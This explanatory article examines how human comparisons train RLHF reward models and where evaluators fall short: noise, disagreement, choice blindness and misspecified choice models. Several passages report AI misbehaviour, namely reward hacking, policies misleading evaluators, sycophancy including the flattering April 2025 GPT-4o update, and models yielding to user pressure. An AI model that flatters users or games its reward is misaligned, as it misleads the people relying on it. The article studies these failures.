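# Limits of human evaluators as the source of preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

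## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a reward model. Human evaluators say which outputs they prefer, the reward model learns to predict their answers, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

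*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the standard form of the method and applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* dates the method's first use on language models to 2019. By 2023 it had become the central way to fine-tune the strongest language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

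### The 2017 method

Some goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) recounts, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated hopping robot do a backflip. The result was clumsier than the flip they taught it with about 900 choices between video clips, which took less than an hour. The teaching goes like this:

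1. The policy, meaning the system in training, acts in its environment. At first it acts at random.
2. The software picks two clips of this behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to an evaluator. The evaluator answers that one clip is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software throws "can't tell" answers away.
3. The reward model, a neural network, learns to give each moment of behaviour a number, so that the totals for the clips predict the choices collected so far.
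4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those numbers. The changed policy produces new clips, and the loop repeats.

These steps all run in parallel, and evaluators see well under 1% of what the policy does. To make good use of the evaluators' time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent evaluators the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

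Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once the feedback stops, the policy reaches situations that no evaluator has judged, and the reward model may overrate them.

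### Why comparisons

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task, and a system that copies a demonstrator struggles to outperform them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judging a task demands much less than performing it. A person who could never steer a robot with many joints can still see which of two attempts went better.

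Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores because, in their practical experience, people compared much more consistently than they scored. Their experiment comparing the two used computer-generated labels and tested which kind the reward model learned from more easily. Comparisons worked clearly better on the robotics tasks, but neither kind was consistently better on Atari.

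Newer studies with real evaluators support the 2017 choice of comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, both by comparing outputs and by scoring them against a checklist. The researchers had used different prompts to produce outputs at three levels of quality. The order implied by the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for checklist scores was 0.150, and scoring took more than twice as long. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 is complete agreement.

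However, agreement does not show that evaluators are accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators can agree because they all respond to the same surface features. In their own test, they avoid this problem only by planting a known difference in quality for the lawyers to find.

### The choice formula

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects rewards with what people pick. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator is more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and that the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. Then

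$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. It is the two-option case of Boltzmann-rational choice, which assumes that people pick better options more often but don't always pick the best one. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

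If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72, so a difference of 1 gives odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73%, and a difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, or 95%.

Evaluators also make plain mistakes, and they make some even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are coin flips. The prediction becomes 0.9 times the formula's value plus 0.05, which pulls everything toward the middle:

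| Difference in reward | Formula alone | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95% |

The predicted probability cannot exceed 95%, however large the difference in reward between the clips. This limits the effect of careless clicks on the reward model. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual answer. Suppose one clip leads by 10 points and the evaluator hits the wrong key. Under the plain formula, the penalty is about 10 and grows with the lead, so a single slip can change the rewards substantially. With the coin flips included, the penalty never exceeds 3.

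Random answers favour neither side, so they tend to cancel out with enough labels. The 10% allowance for them does not correct for mistakes that most evaluators make in the same direction.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 points to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. The choices can therefore show that one output is better than another, but not whether either is good. Zhao and colleagues found the same limit in their work with paintings, where comparisons gave the steadier order but the experts' ratings were needed to place that order on the scale.

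### What the first experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a reward function that the researchers could hide from the policy and use afterwards to measure success. Contractors gave most of the human labels. For comparison, the researchers also ran the method with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

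With 700 comparisons per robotics task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. Human labels did better on one task, a walking robot called Ant. The instructions had told evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful than the original reward function's bonus for staying upright.

The Atari games were harder. On most of them, policies trained on 5,500 human comparisons did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues also count Breakout as a failure, but human comparisons worked well on the racing game Enduro. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points to learn from. The evaluators gave credit for any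 progress toward overtaking, and the policy they trained beat A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the real score.

These are respectable results for a few hours of work by non-experts. The comparisons between individual tasks are less reliable, because each human result comes from a single run while the others are averages of three or five. One of the researchers also supplied the human labels on two of the robotics tasks.

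The set-up also made the evaluators' job easier. The instructions told the contractors what counted as good in each task and in what order of priority, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. They could see what counted, too. The original robotics rewards penalized using too much force at the joints, but the researchers removed that penalty because force does not show up on video. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can pass on a known and visible goal through comparisons, but much weaker evidence about goals that evaluators have to work out for themselves or cannot fully see.

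### Being chosen and being good

Outside such tests, nobody knows the true score, so the reward model's score has to stand in for it. The formula is then used in reverse to infer scores from evaluators' choices, which means that a high probability of being chosen is treated as high quality. If evaluators choose one output over another 95% of the time, the preferred output scores about 3 points higher, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

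Language model developers still train on human comparisons. In the standard formulation, given in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), every answer to a prompt has a fixed but unknown reward that reflects human preference, and this reward is inferred from people's choices between answers using the Bradley-Terry model. Training then raises the estimated reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the choices themselves, so it depends on them just as much. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone who trains on preferences uses pairwise choices. The AI company Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

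OpenAI, which helped build the method, warned in 2017 that its results could only be as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. Casper and colleagues point out that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. Researchers have been slow to check even whether evaluators agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most of the major RLHF papers gave no agreement figures in their methods sections.

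Casper and colleagues write the usual picture of feedback as

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the material to judge (a pair of answers, say), $\mathcal{H}$ is a human whose desires fit a single reward function, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $y_i$ is the resulting feedback. In an appendix they propose a fuller version:

$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\ \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}},\ c_i^{\text{feedback}}\big)$$

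$\mathcal{H}_j$ replaces the single human with one person drawn from a varied group. The context $c_i$ covers the circumstances of the judgement, since the same person may answer differently at another time. The evaluator now judges $v(\pi_\theta, x_i)$, a rendering of $x_i$, instead of $x_i$ itself. The rendering may leave out information or, if the evaluator has tools for inspecting the policy $\pi_\theta$, add some. A companion equation makes similar changes to how the examples arise, because a person often writes the prompts or steers the conversation.

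Without the noise term, variation that the simple picture treats as random is explained by who judged, in what circumstances, and what they saw. For example, if two clips from the robotics tasks look identical on screen and differ only in joint forces, no evaluator's choice can depend on that difference, so collecting more labels would not reveal it.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues divide the problems they survey into tractable ones, which better practice could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which are serious enough that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They twice write that the fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". They must mean "could not", because in the next sentence they recommend avoiding these problems by not using RLHF or compensating for them with other safety measures.

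Their problems with human feedback fall out as follows:

| Problem | Class | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Evaluators with harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Evaluators who deliberately poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
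| Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
| Partial observability: evaluators see only part of what matters | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes |
| Bias from the way developers collect examples | Tractable | Better curation of data |
| Tasks too difficult for people to evaluate well | Fundamental | Human intelligence has limits |
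| Evaluators whom the policy can mislead | Fundamental | Human fallibility remains, especially under optimisation pressure |
| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Good, varied examples take more effort |
| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classes four problems with the reward model as fundamental. Even one person's values are hard to represent with a reward function. A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, though the paper describes this as a limit of AI alignment in general. A reward model can also generalize incorrectly from correct labels. Finally, a policy heavily optimized against an imperfect reward model can score well by exploiting the model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

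The paper rightly calls the line between the classes soft. It counts simple mistakes as tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, though it admits that nobody can eliminate them. It also counts partial observability as tractable because developers could show evaluators more, yet it notes that a person without the time or attention to take in the extra material is in much the same position as before. The two trade-offs over effort would face almost any method that relies on human judgement, so giving up RLHF would not obviously remove them. Sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing what its user already believes, appears in both classes, first among the biases that better selection of evaluators might fix and then among the ways a policy can mislead them.

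## Noisy and inconsistent labels, and the model of choice that interprets them

How much labelling mistakes matter depends on whether people tend to make them in the same direction.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and then 20% of the labels flip at random. A keeps four fifths of its own wins and gains one fifth of B's, so its share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between them shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A still leads, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. The main drawback is extra labelling, since it takes nearly four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that A leads. Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for it. Christiano and colleagues make this kind of correction by allowing for random answers, which is equivalent to assuming a flip rate of 5%.

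In an example from Casper and colleagues, more labels don't help. Option A is worth 1, which evaluators always recognise. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons on average. After 100 comparisons, A's share will usually be between 50% and 70%, so B has a small chance of coming out ahead. After 10,000, A's share will usually be between 59% and 61%, and the wrong ranking is almost certain.

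Part of the problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner seemed. If the same evaluators had given scores, B would have averaged 4 and A 1, so B would have won even though most evaluators overlooked its value. However, Casper and colleagues warn that people's scores are often poorly calibrated, so switching to scores is not a simple fix.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about an evaluator's state of mind. The effects of mood average out if moods vary independently around a stable preference, but if working conditions push most evaluators the same way for months, the effect stays in the data, even when the evaluators never influence each other. They suspect that prolonged stress, for instance from labelling distressing material, has this effect. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

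### Disagreement between evaluators

In early work on language models, published between 2020 and 2022, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers on 63% to 77% of comparisons, according to figures collected by Casper and colleagues. These rates are hard to interpret because mistakes and differing preferences can produce the same level of agreement. If every pair has a right answer and all evaluators make mistakes equally often, 63% agreement means that each person is wrong about a quarter of the time, and 77% means about 13%. But two people picked at random would also agree about 63% of the time if nobody made mistakes and the population's preferences split 75 to 25 on every pair.

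Averaging labels removes random errors, but where evaluators want different things, it keeps the majority's preference and erases the minority's. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat all differences between evaluators as noise.

Some of the disagreement clearly reflects real differences between people, not noise. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful they found the same 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Models predicted the ratings better when they took account of the individual. But personal traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The remaining variation could be error, or values that the questionnaires missed.

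### Inconsistency within one person

Asking the same person the same question again rules out differences between people as the cause of inconsistent answers. Survey researchers have done this for decades. In a 1964 study of political opinion, Philip Converse found that on some issues people's answers changed almost at random from one interview to the next.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that individual people give inconsistent ratings in RLHF data. They searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found that 19.9% of the pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

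Neither figure is an error rate. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, so in the others the person may have seen a better answer the second time. The rate was about 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other.

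In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often such reversals happen.

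The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are more informative:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
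| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the app and reactor prompts. Their differences nearly cancelled out on the app prompts, as random error does, but on the reactor prompts the wording moved the average by 15 points. Collecting more ratings would average out the random error but not the effect of wording. Treating that effect as an inconsistency assumes that the two reactor prompts are equivalent, which was one researcher's judgment.

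Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency skews the overall verdict. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 7 points. They also report that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in the simulated panels of five in their appendix, only 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, changed when all five annotators came from the more consistent half. Another 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half, and the two counts together make up almost exactly 18.6%.

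The consistency measure has its own problems. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary overall. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. People who rate nearly everything in a theme close to 100 may look consistent only because their ratings have little room to vary. Strict annotators could therefore seem more reliable than lenient ones without being so.

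All of this evidence also comes from ratings, while RLHF mostly uses comparisons. Someone whose sense of the scale drifts from day to day might still choose the same response every time. Ratings and choices can also conflict, since psychologists have known since 1971 that people sometimes choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people each chose the better of two AI answers 20 times. Four of those times, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they had to explain why they had picked it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments had found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

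Participants made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary labelling platform would have recorded those choices correctly, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. Failing to notice a swap shows that a person doesn't keep close track of a choice or doesn't care enough to object, but it doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary or that the person would choose differently next time. Of the explanations, 34.5% described the answer that the participant had originally chosen and 21% described the substitute, so many people retained something of their original judgement. The experiment is better evidence against using written explanations to check labels, because people explained choices that they had not made. To find out how stable the choices are, researchers would have to show people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

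Wu also found that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs, which came from an Anthropic dataset, only 56.1% of the time. This is barely better than chance, but it doesn't show whether the participants and the original labelers made errors or had different preferences.

Wu also tested fifteen AI models, all since superseded, as judges. Nine almost always corrected a false statement about which answer they had chosen, but when a user pressed for the other answer, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

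### Training on corrupted labels

In a separate experiment, Wu flipped labels at random in the full Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs and trained two reward models on it, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and one with 2 billion. The reward margin, the average gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers, halved when 16% of labels were flipped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger model's. Accuracy on test pairs fell only slightly at first. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

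This is roughly what the arithmetic of flipped labels predicts. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can change little while the gaps between scores shrink. A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss substantial corruption. At 10% corruption, the smaller model already ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on clean labels. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length as corruption rose.

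Which labels are wrong matters more than how many are wrong. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in one block, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the clear-cut pairs preserved most of the signal, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Random flips at the same rate leave most labels correct at every margin, whereas flipping the closest pairs made every close call wrong. Real evaluators probably make more mistakes on close calls, but nobody would expect them to get every one wrong.

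### Why researchers assume Boltzmann-rational choice

The usual model of choice treats each choice as an independent random draw, with mistakes more likely when the options are close in reward. Researchers favor it mainly because it keeps learning tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady (2022) acknowledge in their position paper against it, *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*.

Because Boltzmann rationality gives every option some chance of being chosen, one strange choice cannot rule out a reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that this model also tolerates many kinds of wrong assumption about how people behave, while the assumption that people always act optimally tolerates none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner who misjudges how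 noisy a person is can still rank policies correctly. Both papers study rewards inferred from observed behavior, but the result on noise is consistent with the example of the 20% flips, where the gap shrank but the order stayed the same.

Lindner and El-Assady object that people's errors are less uniform than a single formula with one level of noise implies. Feedback depends on the person, because experts and novices can judge different things. It also depends on the context, since a doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. And it changes over time, as evaluators learn, tire or lose interest.

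People also repeat the same errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann-rational model given the person's goal still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it assumes each day's error is independent. Most people would predict route A. By the same reasoning, a thousand labels from someone with a fixed habit are not independent pieces of evidence.

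### When the choice model is wrong

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that a wrong model of the person can do more damage than the person's own irrationality. In one simulation, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equal.

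Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their example is contrived, with the person's behaviour distorted at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition that rules out such abrupt distortions, they proved that the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In a test with ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, the inferred reward improved as the model came closer to how people really flew. These results are reassuring when the model is nearly right, but the guarantee weakens as the model moves away from real behaviour. Both studies inferred rewards from people's actions, not from their comparisons.

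In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people compare clips by the quality of the decisions, not by total reward as the 2017 method assumes. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has a higher total because it has lost no points so far, but most people would probably still prefer the second clip.

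They measure the quality of decisions by regret, which is how much a clip reduces the best total reward the system could still have achieved. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best total reward available from a given position onward. Regret is zero if every move was optimal.

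Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so that $V^*(\text{start})$ is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts a 50–50 split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose by regret, the same formula applied to the difference of 4 predicts that the first clip gets 98% of the votes.

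A reward model built on the standard assumption will fit those votes by assigning the first clip 4 more points of reward than the second, although the true rewards were identical. It has learned a measure of good decisions but outputs it as the reward.

Knox and colleagues also proved that even when people choose by total reward, as the standard model assumes, their choices may not reveal the goal. Since only differences in reward affect the choices, adding 2 points to each of the robot's steps changes no choice between clips of equal length. But each step now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best plan is to avoid the goal and wander forever. The problem arises in tasks that can end early, and researchers often avoid it by making every run last the same time. Choices based on regret would differ between the two rewards, because walking away from the goal is a mistake only under the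 original one.

Another of their proofs implies that a little randomness in people's choices can be useful. Imagine a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points, and a safe option worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. People who always choose the clip with the higher total reward will prefer the winning clip to the safe one, and the safe one to the losing one, whatever the size of the prize, so their choices can't be used to tell whether the gamble is worth taking. If people make mistakes more often when the options are close in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gaps are. This works only if the mistakes follow the formula, and that assumption is disputed.

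Knox and colleagues studied how people choose by collecting comparisons from online workers in a simple delivery game, where a vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep. A model based on regret predicted the workers' choices better than one based on total reward, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in areas they know little about.

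The objection probably has less force for language models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can derive the main method for fine-tuning these models from either assumption. The method can therefore stay the same, although the learned numbers mean something different under each assumption.

### Richer models of the evaluator

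One reply to all these criticisms is that the formula can be extended. The simplest extension gives each evaluator $j$ a separate reliability, $\beta_j$:

$$P_j(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If A is 2 points better, an evaluator with $\beta_j = 1$ chooses it 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_j = 0.2$ only 60% of the time. An evaluator who clicks at random has a $\beta_j$ near zero and hardly affects the result. Researchers can add further terms for particular items, or for groups of people who want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view and accept that such extensions could in principle fit the patterns they found.

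One response is to treat different labelling problems differently. An evaluator's random answer about a greeting deserves no weight, while an answer that depends on the question's wording is still informative if the wording stays fixed. To tell these apart, developers need data that most datasets lack, such as repeated questions. Some of this data would be cheap to collect, since repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would add an estimated $250. Repeats reveal random error but not consistent misreadings of the instructions.

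Errors are harder to detect when all evaluators share them. Suppose that everyone who compares Casper and colleagues' two options overlooks B's value 60% of the time. Each person then chooses A in about 60% of comparisons, and a model that estimates each person's reliability separately will infer that they are equally reliable and mildly prefer A. Their choices would be the same if A really were slightly better, so detecting the error requires learning B's value in some other way.

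## How evaluators' liking for agreement produces sycophancy

If most evaluators like answers that agree with the user, a model trained on their labels may become sycophantic, endorsing users' beliefs even when they are false.

### What evaluators reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias toward agreement in 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the evaluators' choices from these features alone. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

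Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer evaluators preferred, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a better one. Truthfulness also helped. The effects were small, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Each estimate holds the other features equal, but an answer that endorses a user's false belief is also less truthful, which lowers its chance of being preferred. So although the analysis shows that evaluators like agreement, it doesn't show that they like it more than truth.

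A second experiment tested whether evaluators would choose agreement over accuracy. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Without looking anything up, five crowd-workers per misconception chose between an answer that argued for it and an answer that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

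The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human comparisons, also usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, perhaps partly because the bare correction contains so little.

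These falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers instructed a model to deceive, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers also weren't the users who held the beliefs, so those who chose the false answer may have been fooled by it rather than swayed by a liking for agreement.

### From labels to behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias in the labels makes the trained model more sycophantic. They start with the reward model, which can learn a difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers only from comparisons that pair one with the other. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the evaluators' preference in each such pair into a difference in reward, and the average of these differences is the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. If evaluators prefer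 the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, the gap is $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5.

Next comes training, in an idealised form that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{sr}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $s$ is the strength of optimisation. If the starting model endorses the user's false belief in a share $p$ of its answers, the trained model does so in a share

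$$\frac{p\,m_{\text{agree}}}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

where $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $e^{sr}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. Training raises sycophancy exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. When $s$ is small, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1 + sr$, so the direction depends only on which group has the higher mean reward.

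Take the gap of 0.5 and assume that all answers within a group earn the same reward. The odds of agreement then grow by a factor of $e^{0.5s}$:

| Strength of optimisation | Share agreeing, if it starts at 30% | Share agreeing, if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

At strength 4, a model that starts at 30% endorses the false belief more often than the evaluators preferred answers endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues note that training hardly changes a model that is already confident of the truth, because such a model rarely produces agreeing answers. The last column suggests that this protection weakens under strong optimisation.

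The assumption of equal rewards strongly affects the result. Suppose instead that every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth is excellent and earns 5. Agreeing answers still earn 0.5 more on average, and evaluators would choose them in 66% of mixed pairs. Yet training at strength 1 reduces agreement from 30% to 7%, because it shifts probability to the excellent corrections. Training can also increase agreement when corrections score higher on average, if a few sycophantic answers earn very high rewards.

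### Tests of the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models score agreement above correction. They used prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On the others, optimisation should make the model less sycophantic.

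They checked this with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as predicted. This result partly follows from the method, since the same reward model scored the instructed answers and selected the new ones. But a different model wrote the new answers, without being told to agree or correct, so the reward model's preference held for more than one set of answers.

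The instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been rewarding an encouraging style. The public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, may also differ from the larger ones that companies use. Because the experiments begin with finished reward models, they can't show that evaluators' liking for agreement produced the bias.

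Sharma and colleagues measured whether Claude 2 tailored its feedback to the user's opinion of a text, adopted answers the user suggested, and repeated the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. Reinforcement learning increased tailored feedback and repeated mistakes. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model, applied to an earlier Claude model, reduced adopted answers and repeated mistakes. The theory allows for both increases and decreases in sycophancy, so testing it properly requires measuring the rewards in each case.

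### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

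Thumbs-up data differs from the comparisons used in standard RLHF. Users rate a single answer to their own question, without instructions, and may already hold the belief it endorses. Paid evaluators choose between two answers, often to someone else's prompt, and follow the developer's guidelines. The episode is therefore much stronger evidence about users' approval as a reward than about paid evaluators. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary signal consisted of, but if it included paid comparisons, they may even have helped to limit the sycophancy.

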